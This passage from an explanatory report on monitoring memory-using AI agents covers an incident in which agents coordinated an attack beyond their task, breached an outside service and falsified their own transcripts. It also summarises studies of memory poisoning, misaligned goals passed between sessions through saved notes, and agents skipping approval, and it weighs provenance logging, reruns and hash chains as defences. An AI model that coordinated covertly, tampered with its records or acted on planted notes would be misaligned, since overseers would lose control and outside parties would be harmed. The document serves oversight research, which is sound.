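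Comparing runs also made the cause of the agents' behaviour easier to see. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

METR's investigators could not query the model behind most of the activity, so they worked mainly from the messages and transcripts, without activation readings. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. OpenAI's analysis of the agents' behaviour also relied on their written reasoning, actions and outputs.

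At first the investigators had only about 285 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. These held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and the investigators were very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. After OpenAI gave them a nearly complete set, they could match most messages to the agents that had written and read them, and they traced 93 of a sample of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced each one. This let them reconstruct the large joint projects. The improvement is good evidence that linking records across runs helps, but the investigators also had more transcripts and more time, which could also explain some of it.

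The incident also shows how difficult it can be to inspect written reasoning. The messages were strings of abbreviations that were hard to understand without knowing what the writer had been doing. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time.

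### Whether good interpretability and ordinary logs are enough

A critic could say that nobody needed to see the whole plan to stop the attack. One suspicious run is enough to raise an alarm, and many agents wrote that they knew the attack was outside their task. OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff also had an early warning on 27 June, when they investigated a security alert and found that agents in an evaluation were using the shared service as a message board. They decided that they didn't need to stop the run, and more records might not have changed that decision.

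Henry adds that the incident can't show that interpretability fails on agents because, judging by the reports, nobody tried it.

These are good points about detection, but OpenAI made its estimate after learning what to look for, and a full test would also count the false alarms across the tens of thousands of agents it had launched. OpenAI already does a form of system-level monitoring, since its monitor reads tool actions and sequences of activity as well as written reasoning. It also plans to define when staff must respond to unauthorised coordination between runs.

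The critic can also question the claim by Zhu and colleagues that agents have "emergent failure modes", in which the behaviour of the system "cannot be reduced to the sum of component-level explanations". "Emergent" may only mean that nobody has finished the analysis. In the equations for the agent's loop, the model f, the rule U for updating the store, the retrieval step R and the rule B for building the next context determine everything that happens, apart from chance and whatever comes back from outside. Someone who understood all four and had a complete log could therefore explain everything the system did.

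The critic is right in principle, and Zhu and colleagues give no example of a failure that such an analysis could not explain. But U, R and B lie outside the model, and anyone who studies them and logs what passes through them is already monitoring the system. In the earlier example based on Hutchins's cockpit, one crew missed far more errors than the other only because a pilot copied his colleague's dial. A description of who reads from where explains the difference, but separate descriptions of the pilots and the dials would leave that out. Zhu and colleagues' argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, that explaining the parts is not enough without knowing how they are connected.

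Even an overseer who understood every part very well would struggle to predict a long task. If she predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and her errors are independent, her chance of predicting all 100 steps of a task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A log avoids this problem when she is explaining a past task, because it records the steps she would otherwise have to predict.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "ordinary logs" contain. METR's investigators made most of their links afterwards, by searching transcripts for the text of messages, so investigators can reconstruct a plan from logs that weren't designed for that. But they needed six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of AI use, and they did this weeks after the attack. An overseer who wants to stop a plan while agents are carrying it out would need the links much sooner.

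### A test that could settle the dispute

Zhu and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures. They also suggest building test systems with planted faults. Researchers could use these to test the critic's claim directly.

Researchers would plant some faults inside a model, such as a tendency to misread invoices, and others in a memory store, such as a shortened note, or between runs, such as an agent acting on another's mistaken message. They would then randomly assign investigators to three groups and give each group the same amount of time. The first group would get the best available readings of the model's internals and a separate log of each run. The second would get records that link each item across stores, tools and runs, but no internal readings. The third would get everything the other two got. The researchers would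 count how many faults each group found and how often it blamed a part that was working properly. They would also rerun the agents to check whether each group's fixes lowered the error rate.

| Result for faults in stores and between runs | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Internal readings with separate logs do as well as having everything | The critic, since linked records add little |
| Linked records do as well as having everything, and internal readings with separate logs do worse | System-level monitoring, since internal readings add little |
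| Having everything does better than either alone | Using both |

The mix of faults would have to be realistic, because the researchers could otherwise decide the result in advance by choosing which faults to include. Gao's proof shows that internal readings cannot reveal who wrote a note if the text gives no sign of it, so a test full of perfectly forged notes would favour linked records, while internal readings would do better if most of the faults were misread invoices. To choose a fair mix, the researchers would need to know how often each kind of fault causes real failures, which would require companies to investigate and report small incidents as well as famous ones.

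## How stored memory changes behaviour when the weights do not change

The online shop's agent had the same weights before and after the deadline disappeared from its note about supplier tests. Since 2025, several research groups have run controlled versions of this case. They keep the model fixed, change the contents of the agent's memory store and count how often the agent acts unsafely. The contents often make a large difference, although some published figures exaggerate it.

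### The same-weights argument

Write b(θ, M) for the share of runs in which an agent with weights θ and memory store M does something unsafe, with the harness, tools and task held fixed. The argument then has three steps:

1. Someone who examines only the weights reaches a verdict V(θ), which does not depend on M.
2. Two deployments can have the same θ but different stores, M₁ and M₂, such that b(θ, M₁) is close to 0 and b(θ, M₂) is high.
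3. V(θ) is the same for both deployments, so if it is meant to say whether a deployment is safe, it is wrong about one of them.

Better tools for analysing the weights would not help, because the weights do not contain the information that distinguishes the two deployments. Only step 2 needs experimental evidence.

A user's request also changes what a model does without changing its weights, and nobody thinks this makes it pointless to test models. But a memory store can last for months and grow every day from sessions that no person has read, whereas a request normally lasts for one session and the user knows what it says.

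The argument does not apply to activation monitoring, which also responds to whatever the store has added to the context.

### How much the weights could reveal

A defender of weight analysis can reply that a good analysis would not stop at a single verdict. It would work out how the model would respond to any note at all, and that is a fact about θ. A locksmith who has studied a lock can say which keys would open it without seeing anyone's keys. In the same way, an analyst who fully understood θ would know b(θ, M) for every possible store. If she could show that

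b(θ, M) ≤ ε for every M

for some acceptably small ε, she could call every deployment safe without opening a single store.

The reply is correct, but this guarantee is false for any model where step 2 is true. For such a model, the analyst could only describe which stores are dangerous, and she would have to open a deployment's store to see whether it fits the description.

The guarantee would also be very hard to establish. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could receive 100,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, different notes of 50 tokens each, and a store usually holds far more than 50 tokens. Tests can cover only a tiny sample of the possible notes, so the analyst would need a general account of how the model treats them, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks.

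For some notes, the right response also depends on where the model is working. In the earlier example, two shops had the same note in their memory stores, but skipping the tests was right in only one of them. To be safe in both, a model would have to run the tests or ask a person regardless of the note, and developers could then no longer use a note to let it skip the tests.

A narrower guarantee is more realistic. An analyst might be able to show that a model will not copy its own weights to an outside computer, whatever its notes contain. Such a guarantee would not prevent the shop's pricing fault, but it would cover some of the worst things an agent could do.

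### Agents that learn from their own work

An agent can become less safe by taking notes on harmless work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a programming agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model, work on a standard set of software problems for three rounds and summarise the strategies it had learned. They then sent it requests for harmful code. Without the summaries, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests and carried out 0.6%. With the summaries in its context, it refused 54.4%, carried out 20.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25%.

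The weights were the same before and after, so the added text must have caused the change. It is less clear what in the text mattered, because the comparison was with no memory. Any long passage about solving programming problems might have had some of the same effect.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the model a history of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. The seven leading models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did nothing unsafe without the histories but acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average with them. In one case, a user had been shot and the medical agent offered only reassurance and deep breathing. The researchers wrote the histories to lead the models to act unsafely, so real histories would probably do so less often.

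In a longer simulation, a customer service agent built its own history over 100 rounds. Its safety stayed about the same until round 60, then suddenly collapsed, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before the collapse, received a high rating, and then begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of personal assistants that shared a model. After each task, one assistant could revise its standing instructions, its procedures for keeping and retrieving memories, or its tools, depending on the test. The other could not revise its set-up. The assistants that revised themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and their partners failed none. Changes to memory procedures alone led to 89 failures in 240 tests, with failure rates ranging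 from 18.8% with Grok 4.3 to 70% with Kimi K2.5.

The zero comes partly from how the researchers chose the tests. Their software repeatedly rewrote each test, looking for versions that the self-revising assistant would fail and its partner would pass. Across all the versions it tried, the self-revising assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and their partners failed 833 (24%). This difference of eight percentage points is a better guide to the size of the effect than 316 against zero, though it also comes from a search for failures. Self-revision also helped the assistants, which completed 47.2% of the tasks in the selected tests, compared with 35.7% for their partners.

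The same study offers some support for reading the chain of thought. A monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught 88.9% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to memory procedures but only 54.8% of those that followed changes to tools, where the fault could be inside the tool and not appear in the reasoning.

### Misleading notes and harmless ones

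In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave nine models memory stores that mixed correct notes with misleading ones. A misleading note might record that coffee cured someone's headache and leave out any medical caution. The models answered 108 questions about topics such as health and money, and carried out 83 tasks with tools. Each case had three rounds, and the model's answers went into the store after each one. The researchers also ran the same cases without memory for some of the models.

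| Share of unsafe responses, round 1 and round 3 | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Qwen3-32B | 50.5%, 66.7% | 85.2%, 89.8% |
| Questions, Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6%, 64.8% | 84.2%, 79.6% |
| Questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3%, 21.2% | 67.0%, 55.0% |
| Tool tasks, Qwen3-32B | 78.3%, 89.2% | 77.1%, 89.2% |
| Tool tasks, Qwen3-Next-80B | 77.1%, 88.0% | 78.3%, 84.3% |

The notes made every model much less safe on the questions but made almost no difference on the tool tasks, where the models did badly even without them. Unsafe behaviour on the tool tasks rose from round to round, and it rose just as much without a memory store, probably because the later tasks were harder.

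Feedback made a clearer difference over time. When a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe answers to the questions rose from 66% in the first round to 80% in the third. Without the feedback, it fell from 67% to 55%.

A memory store can cause harm even when nothing in it is misleading. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, describe an assistant at a medical practice that keeps accurate notes about one diabetic patient and later copies them into a reply to another patient. To measure such failures, they froze an agent's memory at intervals as it grew and asked the same questions each time. They counted an unsafe reply only if the same model gave a safe reply without memory and they could trace the unsafe part to something in the store.

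The researchers needed to keep the questions fixed because watching an agent over time had misled them. When they ran an agent through a real mailbox from Enron, an energy company heading for collapse, its violations mounted month after month. Violations also mounted for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

Memory still raised violation rates when the questions were fixed. In two simulated offices, memory systems that searched widely through old records reached violation rates of about 30% to 50% as the records piled up. A system that kept only recent exchanges mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates exaggerate the everyday risk, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused trouble in a trial run. With randomly chosen questions, violation rates were lower but still rose as records accumulated.

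Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work directly on a developer's computer. They gave each agent up to 20,000 tokens of notes about routine programming, then asked it to do jobs in which it might expose a password. Longer notes led to more exposed passwords in all seven combinations of model and harness they tried. GPT-5.4's exposure rate levelled off at 10% of jobs in OpenClaw but reached 30% in SecLaw, a similar harness. An assessment of GPT-5.4's weights alone could not have predicted both rates.

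### Content planted by outsiders

If an agent saves notes on what it reads, an outsider can try to plant harmful content in its memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 310 such cases from when the content was saved to a later, ordinary task, using every combination of three models, two harnesses and four memory systems. On average, the planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the harmful result in 50.3%.

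The combinations let the researchers hold the weights fixed while changing the software around them. With GPT-5.5, the harmful result occurred in 41% to 61% of cases, depending on the harness and memory system. The differences were larger when the researchers asked the agent to clean up its store. Success meant removing the planted content and keeping the useful notes. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, the agent succeeded in 93% of the affected cases in one harness and 24% in the other. The researchers ran each case only once per combination, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

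### A goal carried over to a later session

The agent can also write the harmful note itself. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (October 2026), Das, Tay and colleagues studied whether a misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues a goal its operator and user would not endorse, could use memory to get a later agent to carry out that goal. They tested 11 models in 20 scenarios, such as deleting the only off-site backup or reporting an innocent bank customer for fraud.

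Each run had two sessions. In the first, a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) made the agent misaligned, but the agent lacked the permission or opportunity to act. In the second, an agent with a neutral prompt received an unrelated task in a setting where the harmful action was possible. Only the memory store carried over. A run counted as a success for the misaligned goal if the first agent saved the goal to memory and the second agent carried it out.

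This happened in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal. It happened in 18% when the prompt described only what the agent valued, without a goal or any instruction to save one. These averages cover ten models and exclude Claude Fable 5, because the provider's safety filters blocked most of its scenarios. With a stated goal, the rate ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

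The researchers compared two defences on a matched set of 156 pairs of model and scenario:

| Defence | Runs in which the later agent carried out the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Another model checks each note before the agent saves it | 34% |
| The agent has no memory tools | 11% |

The last figure is above zero because the agents could still leave ordinary files on the machine, and later agents sometimes found them.

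None of these rates measures how often AI agents do this in normal use. The misalignment came from prompts, and the researchers used an automated search to find a prompt that worked for each model and scenario. They describe their results as evidence that the behaviour is possible, but do not show that misalignment acquired in training would have the same effect.

The control runs are the most useful part for the same-weights argument. The researchers repeated every scenario with a neutral prompt in the first session as well as the second, and no agent pursued the harmful goal. In the fraud scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro froze the innocent customer's account in seven of eight runs that followed a misaligned session and in none of the eight control runs. The second agent had the same weights, prompt and task in both conditions, and only the store differed, which makes this a clear case of step 2.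 The misaligned agent also had the same weights as the normal one, so someone examining the weights would have seen a single model throughout.

Saved goals often lasted, even when the researchers inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the one that saved the goal and the later one that could act on it. In five of the eight tests where the store grew substantially during those sessions, the later agent still acted on the goal nearly as often as it could have. In another test, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the saved goal during unrelated work and added a warning to the store that the goal was malicious. Later sessions then stopped following it. A store can therefore also make an agent safer than its weights alone would suggest.

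### The danger of trusting notes automatically

In most of these experiments, the agent treated what it found in its store as something it could act on. Clark and Chalmers included Otto's notebook in his mind partly because he automatically endorsed what was written in it, but such automatic endorsement is a risk in an agent with permissions. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates permission to store something from the authority to influence an action. For example, a company may want its agent to keep a supplier's letter on file without treating it as an instruction to pay.

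Agents often lose track of who made a claim when they rewrite what they have read into short notes. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, give the example of the note "The user lives in Seattle". If the user said so, the agent may update the user's profile. If the claim came from someone else's report, the agent should ask first. The researchers built 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but the user stated it in one and never endorsed it in the other. They tested seven ways of writing notes with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some unendorsed claims were stored as if the agent could act on them.

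The researchers then gave each model a finished note and a later task and recorded whether it took the action in question. The figures are averages over the seven models.

| What the model received | Acted without the user's authority | Acted with the user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
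| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a label stating its authority | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The source in words and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With the claim alone, the models acted about equally often in both cases, as they had to, since the text was the same.

The general warning made the models more cautious about everything, so they also did less of what users had authorised. Shao and colleagues got a partial improvement from similar advice, telling agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves. The programming agent's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

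The labels worked much better because they supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote the labels used in the table themselves, but they also tested a complete system in which a model worked out each note's label from the original conversation. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 to none, and the number of authorised tasks completed hardly changed (139 without labels and 140 with them). Such labels depend on provenance records, because nobody can recover a note's source once it is missing from both the note and the records.

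Even when the information is present, behaviour still depends on the model. Given the bare claim with a label, GPT-5.5 took 1.4% of the unauthorised actions, while GPT-5.4 mini took 33.1%. Analysing the weights might explain that difference.

### Finding the fault by swapping weights and stores

When a note leads to harm, the fault may lie in the note, in the model's readiness to follow it, or in a harness that presents notes as trusted. The agent's logs may not show which. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) used one log-based method to trace the source of 64 failures that bad memory had caused, and the method attributed all of them to the model.

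Swapping the parts is a more reliable way to separate the causes. Suppose a company has offices in Leeds and Cardiff, each with an agent that pays invoices. A manager must approve any invoice above £1,500. The agents use the same harness but have different models and different stores. In 100 test runs with large invoices, the Leeds agent pays without approval twice and the Cardiff agent does so 62 times. An investigator copies both stores, prevents the test runs from changing the copies, and tries each model with each store. The table shows three sets of results she might get, all with invented numbers.

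| Unapproved payments in 100 runs | Fault in the store | Fault in the model | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds model, Leeds store | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leeds model, Cardiff store | 59 | 3 | 10 |
| Cardiff model, Leeds store | 3 | 60 | 4 |
| Cardiff model, Cardiff store | 62 | 62 | 62 |

The top and bottom rows are the systems the company actually runs, and they are identical in all three columns, so only the swaps can distinguish the explanations. If her results match the "Fault in the store" column, retraining the Cardiff model would waste money. If they match the "Fault in the model" column, cleaning out the store would achieve nothing.

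In the last column, neither the Cardiff model nor the Cardiff store does much harm without the other. Writing L for Leeds and C for Cardiff, the size of this joint effect is

I = b(θ_C, M_C) − b(θ_C, M_L) − b(θ_L, M_C) + b(θ_L, M_L)

which gives 62 − 4 − 10 + 2 = 50 percentage points. It would be 2 points in the store column and 1 in the model column. With 100 runs for each pair, chance could move the figure of 50 by about 12 points either way, so the investigator could be confident that the joint effect was real.

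Researchers have carried out parts of this test. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) paired three models that wrote memories with four that read them, and most of the reading models answered more accurately when they used memories written by GPT-5.6 Luna. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) separates the information lost in writing, retrieval and reading when a new model takes over an old memory store. Both papers study accuracy, not safety.

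*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) examines how a model behaves after taking over another model's history. When Qwen3.5-27B inherited the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it checked its work less and mentioned its budget less, almost down to the smaller model's levels. The effect was weaker on web searches. A company that upgrades its model but keeps the old history may therefore keep some of the old model's habits.

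Das, Tay and colleagues ran a safety version with three of the four combinations. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a harmful goal in two of eight runs when it had written the notes itself, and in all eight when Gemini 3.6 Flash had written them. GPT-5.6 Sol's weights were the same in every run. The researchers chose this scenario as a striking example, so the typical difference is smaller. Still, the result suggests that testing a model with its own notes can understate the risk of giving it another model's notes.

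Suppose the company's investigator gets the results in the last column, where both the model and the store are needed. She still has to find the note responsible. If there is only one, she can remove half of the Cardiff notes, rerun the tests to see which half contains it, and repeat the process on that half. This takes about nine rounds for 400 notes. She finds "Pay regular suppliers straight away." The Leeds model usually treats this as an instruction about timing and still asks for approval, while the Cardiff model treats it as permission to skip approval.

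She can then test the harness too. Suppose she has it label every note to say who wrote it and that the note does not replace a manager's approval, and that unapproved payments by the Cardiff model with the Cardiff store then fall from 62 to 6. Rewording the note, changing the model or labelling the notes would each have prevented most of the payments, but they differ in what else they would fix. Rewording the note fixes only that note. A better model would help in every office that used it, but the company may have to wait months for one. The labels would take effect at once and also cover the next ambiguous note, provided the model acts on them.

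## What system-level monitoring would have to record

The investigator who compared the Leeds and Cardiff offices needed about nine rounds of test runs to find one bad note among 400. If the harness had recorded which notes the Cardiff agent retrieved before each unapproved payment, she could have started with a handful of notes. Companies have to decide in advance to keep such records, because nobody can later recover a search result or an overwritten line that no software saved.

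### Following the shop's note

Hutchins followed landing speeds from a card to a dial and asked what could go wrong at each transfer. The same method shows what the online shop should have recorded before its agent skipped the supplier tests.

| Transfer | What could go wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's message to Tuesday's note | The agent leaves out a condition or turns a guess into a fact | Who wrote the note, when, in which session and from which message |
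| Tuesday's note to Thursday's | The clean-up job drops words | Both versions, and the program or model that made the change |
| Memory store to Monday's context | The search misses a note, or the harness cuts one short | The search terms, the results and the exact text placed in the context |
| Context to action | The model misreads a note or follows one it should question | The full context, the chain of thought, the action and the model's settings |
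| Action to tool and back | The tool uses old data or fails silently | The exact input and output, and the tool's version |
| One agent to another | A request loses its conditions or its source | The message, its sender, its readers and the step at which each read it |

The shop also needs to record which versions of the model and harness were running, because changing either can make the same note lead to a different action.

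The records have to include the text itself. An entry reading "note updated, Thursday 02:14" would show that the note had changed but not that a deadline was now missing from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and editing those notes made the agent rely on the claim less. An overseer can detect this shift in confidence only by comparing the note with the user's original message.

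Notes that the search missed are harder to record because they never reach the context. But if the harness saves every change to the store, an investigator can rebuild the store as it was on Monday morning, without a full copy for every step, and look for warnings the agent should have found.

### Provenance graphs

These records become much more useful once software links them. A provenance graph has a point for each item, such as a message, a note or an action, and an arrow from each item to whatever came from it. The shop's graph would include this path:

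developer's message → Tuesday's note → Thursday's note → Monday's context → decision to skip the tests → release with wrong prices

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published a general format for such graphs in 2013. The format also records the activity that produced each item and the person or program responsible.

An investigator can trace the graph backwards from the wrong prices to find the missing deadline, and forwards from Thursday's note to find every other session that used it. Lin and colleagues propose that every item in a store should have a record that an authorised auditor can search and that leads back through every summary and merger to the original entry.

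A graph shows only what could have influenced an item. If a model reads a whole session and writes ten notes about it, the software has to treat every note as depending on every message. Lin and colleagues measured this problem in LinEra, a system that deletes everything derived from a deleted source. In ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived notes when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time.

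The wider deletion also lowered question-answering scores more. The system that summarised whole sessions fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100, while the system with smaller summaries fell from 31.8 to 30.7. The system with smaller summaries also scored higher before the deletion, so its more precise graph did not come with lower accuracy in this test. The test covered one small model, and some jobs may need summaries of longer passages.

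### Restoring an earlier memory

Once the shop finds the shortened note, it could return the whole store to its state on Wednesday. Software engineers call this a rollback. It brings back the words "until Friday", but it also brings back anything the shop has since deleted for good reason, such as the address of a customer who asked on Friday to have it removed. Lin and colleagues therefore define a correct rollback, in slightly simplified notation, as

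L(rollback(M(t), t₀)) = P(L(M(t₀)))

Here M(t) is the store now, M(t₀) is the store at the earlier time, and L selects the part the agent can read. P removes whatever the company has since deleted or no longer allows the agent to see. The restored store should match Wednesday's except for the customer's address, which is removed.

A rollback also discards useful notes the agent has written since Wednesday. The shop could instead correct the one bad note, but it would then have to find everything the agent had derived from it. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which an agent turned its experience into written skills over several rounds. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the agent's lost performance. Also removing the skills derived from them recovered more, though not all of it.

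Neither repair changes anything outside the store. Customers who paid too much still need refunds, and if the agent told another company's agent that the tests were optional, that agent may have saved the message.

### Rerunning Monday without the note

The graph shows that the shortened note reached Monday's context, but the agent might have skipped the tests anyway. To find out, an investigator can apply Boman's test to the note itself. She restores the context as it was just before the decision, runs the step many times with the note and many times without it, and compares how often the agent skips the tests:

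D = P(skip | with the note) − P(skip | without the note)

She should run the agent on a copy of the shop's systems so that no test releases real code. In these invented results, she also tries two other versions of the context.

| What the agent receives | Runs that skip the tests, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The shortened note | 90 |
| No note | 3 |
| An unrelated note of the same length | 4 |
| The note with "until Friday" restored | 5 |

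D is 87 percentage points, and with 100 runs of each kind, chance could move it by about 7 points either way. The control with the unrelated note shows that the content of the shortened note mattered, not just the presence of another line of text. Restoring the deadline shows which words made the difference.

These figures also say something about what happened on Monday itself. If the note never makes the agent run tests that it would otherwise have skipped, the chance that the note was necessary for Monday's decision is

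(0.90 − 0.03) / 0.90 ≈ 0.97

Detecting a note's effect on a rare action takes many more runs. If a note raises the rate of some dangerous action from 1% to 3%, the investigator needs about 760 runs with the note and 760 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. Testing every note in a large store this way would take a huge number of runs, so she needs the retrieval records to choose which notes to test.

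An action's frequency is also different from the harm it does. Lin and colleagues mention counterfactual memory regret, which compares losses on later tasks with a clean memory and with an edited one. If one in ten of the shop's untested changes contains an error that costs £2,000, the shortened note costs an average of £174 per release (0.87 × 0.1 × £2,000).

### When the rerun misleads

The test can clear a harmful note if another note says the same thing. Suppose the agent had also saved "Supplier tests are optional at the moment" in a second file. The investigator tries every combination:

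| Notes in the context | Runs that skip the tests, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Both | 90 |
| Only "OK to skip supplier tests" | 88 |
| Only "Supplier tests are optional at the moment" | 87 |
| Neither | 3 |

Removing both notes lowers the rate by 87 points, but removing either one alone lowers it by only two or three, so someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered. SHAP's formula would attribute 44 points to one and 43 to the other. The provenance graph can show that both notes came from Tuesday's message, which gives the investigator a reason to test them together. If two people had independently written the same thing, she would have to notice the similarity by reading the context.

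The investigator also has to restart the agent from the step where the note first entered its context. If the agent read the note at step 3 and wrote "skip the supplier tests" in its plan at step 4, removing the note at step 40 will change little because the plan is still there. The agent may also find the permission elsewhere during a rerun, for example in an old transcript, and the rerun then won't show how it would act without that permission.

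Replaying the outside world is often the hardest part. The supplier's test server was down on Tuesday but may be working now. The investigator can replay the tool results that the harness recorded, but once the agent does something it did not do on Monday, she has to simulate the result. She also needs the same model, and knowing the version number doesn't help if the provider has withdrawn that version. A company that wants to run such tests therefore needs an agreement with the provider about how long the version will remain available.

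### Where activations and written reasoning fit

Reruns can show that the note changed the decision, but not how the model understood the note. Monday's chain of thought might contain the sentence "The project notes allow me to skip these tests", and the investigator would then know which note to remove first. Written reasoning is also the most convenient place to find out what an agent plans to do next, while there is still time to stop it.

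| Question about the shop's fault | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Who gave the permission, and when did it expire? | The provenance graph |
| Which relevant notes did the search miss? | The rebuilt store and the search results |
| What reason did the agent give, and what did it plan next? | The chain of thought |
| Did the model register a risk that it didn't mention? | Activations |
| Would it have run the tests without the note? | Reruns |

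If a note doesn't show who wrote it, only records from outside the model can establish its author. The agent's stated reason appears only in the chain of thought, and only activations give direct evidence of something the model computed but never wrote or acted on.

Saving every activation is impractical and largely unnecessary, since anyone with the same weights and the saved context can recompute them after an incident. However, Lin and colleagues cite work in which a model made different decisions when it reused stored activations than when it recomputed them from the same visible text. The stored values carried information from the context in which the model had first computed them, so the harness should also record that context. The shop holds the notes and the model's provider holds the weights, so the two companies would have to cooperate.

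System records can also reduce false alarms from an activation monitor. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a 20-step task. If the harness runs the monitor only before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a rewritten or unverified note, and this happens twice in the task, the chance falls to about 10%. But the monitor will miss any danger at the other 18 steps.

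### Volume, privacy and tampering

Suppose an agent takes 400 steps a day, with an average context of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 new tokens per step. Saving the whole context at every step would take about 100 megabytes a day. Saving each piece of text once and recording where it was used would take about 2 megabytes, which costs little to store. But those 2 megabytes hold about 300,000 words, which would take a person 20 hours to read.

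The records also contain whatever the agent has seen. One customer's address may appear in her message, in a note, in a summary of that note and in many contexts. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, points out that a tracing format can describe how to record prompts and replies, but that the operator must decide whether to keep them and who may read them.

Storing each text once also helps with privacy, because the company can delete the address in one place and keep the arrows that show where it went. The company still has to find and edit any summaries that repeat the address. After the deletion, an investigator can no longer rerun the affected steps exactly, so a company that honours every deletion request cannot keep a perfect record.

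An agent that can edit its own records is a more serious problem. In the July 2026 incident, some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. The logging software therefore has to run outside the agent's control, and the agent must not have permission to change what it writes. A hash chain adds some protection. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and each record's fingerprint includes the one before it:

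hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record i and H is the function that calculates fingerprints. If someone alters record 50, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest fingerprint on another machine can detect the change.

The chain does not show that a record was true when the software wrote it. If an agent falsely reports that it ran the tests and the harness logs that report, the chain preserves the false claim. The log therefore needs the result from the program that runs the tests. Lin and colleagues describe a defence built on this principle, in which an agent may skip a supposedly completed check only if the trusted software that carries out its actions wrote a receipt for it.

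### The limits of human attention

People may not read even a complete, accurate log. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent gradually weakens the abilities that oversight requires. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. They also do less of the underlying work, so they lose the skill to notice mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators of highly automated systems are least prepared to step in when they finally have to.

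Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better explanations and richer audit logs would help but would not be enough to solve the problem. People seldom study every detail, an explanation can be wrong, and seeing the agent's recommendation first makes people more likely to agree with it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, training could also reward future models for plans that a tired reviewer will accept without much thought.

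Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from people's accounts of their own experience. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which studies software developers, notes that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. It is therefore uncertain how quickly overseers of AI agents lose their skills. The problem of volume is clearer, since nobody can read 20 hours of records a day.

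A practical system would have to show people much less. The shop's agent might rewrite 30 notes in a week, and software could pick out the three that had lost a date, a condition or a source. A reviewer who saw Thursday's two versions side by side, with "until Friday" crossed out, could spot the problem in seconds. Software that looks for lost dates will miss other changes, so the shop should also check a few notes at random.

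Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. If the shop plants 20 bad rewrites a month and the number a reviewer catches falls from 18 to 11, she needs a break or a different task. They also recommend that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's, and that no one who benefits from quick approval be the approver.

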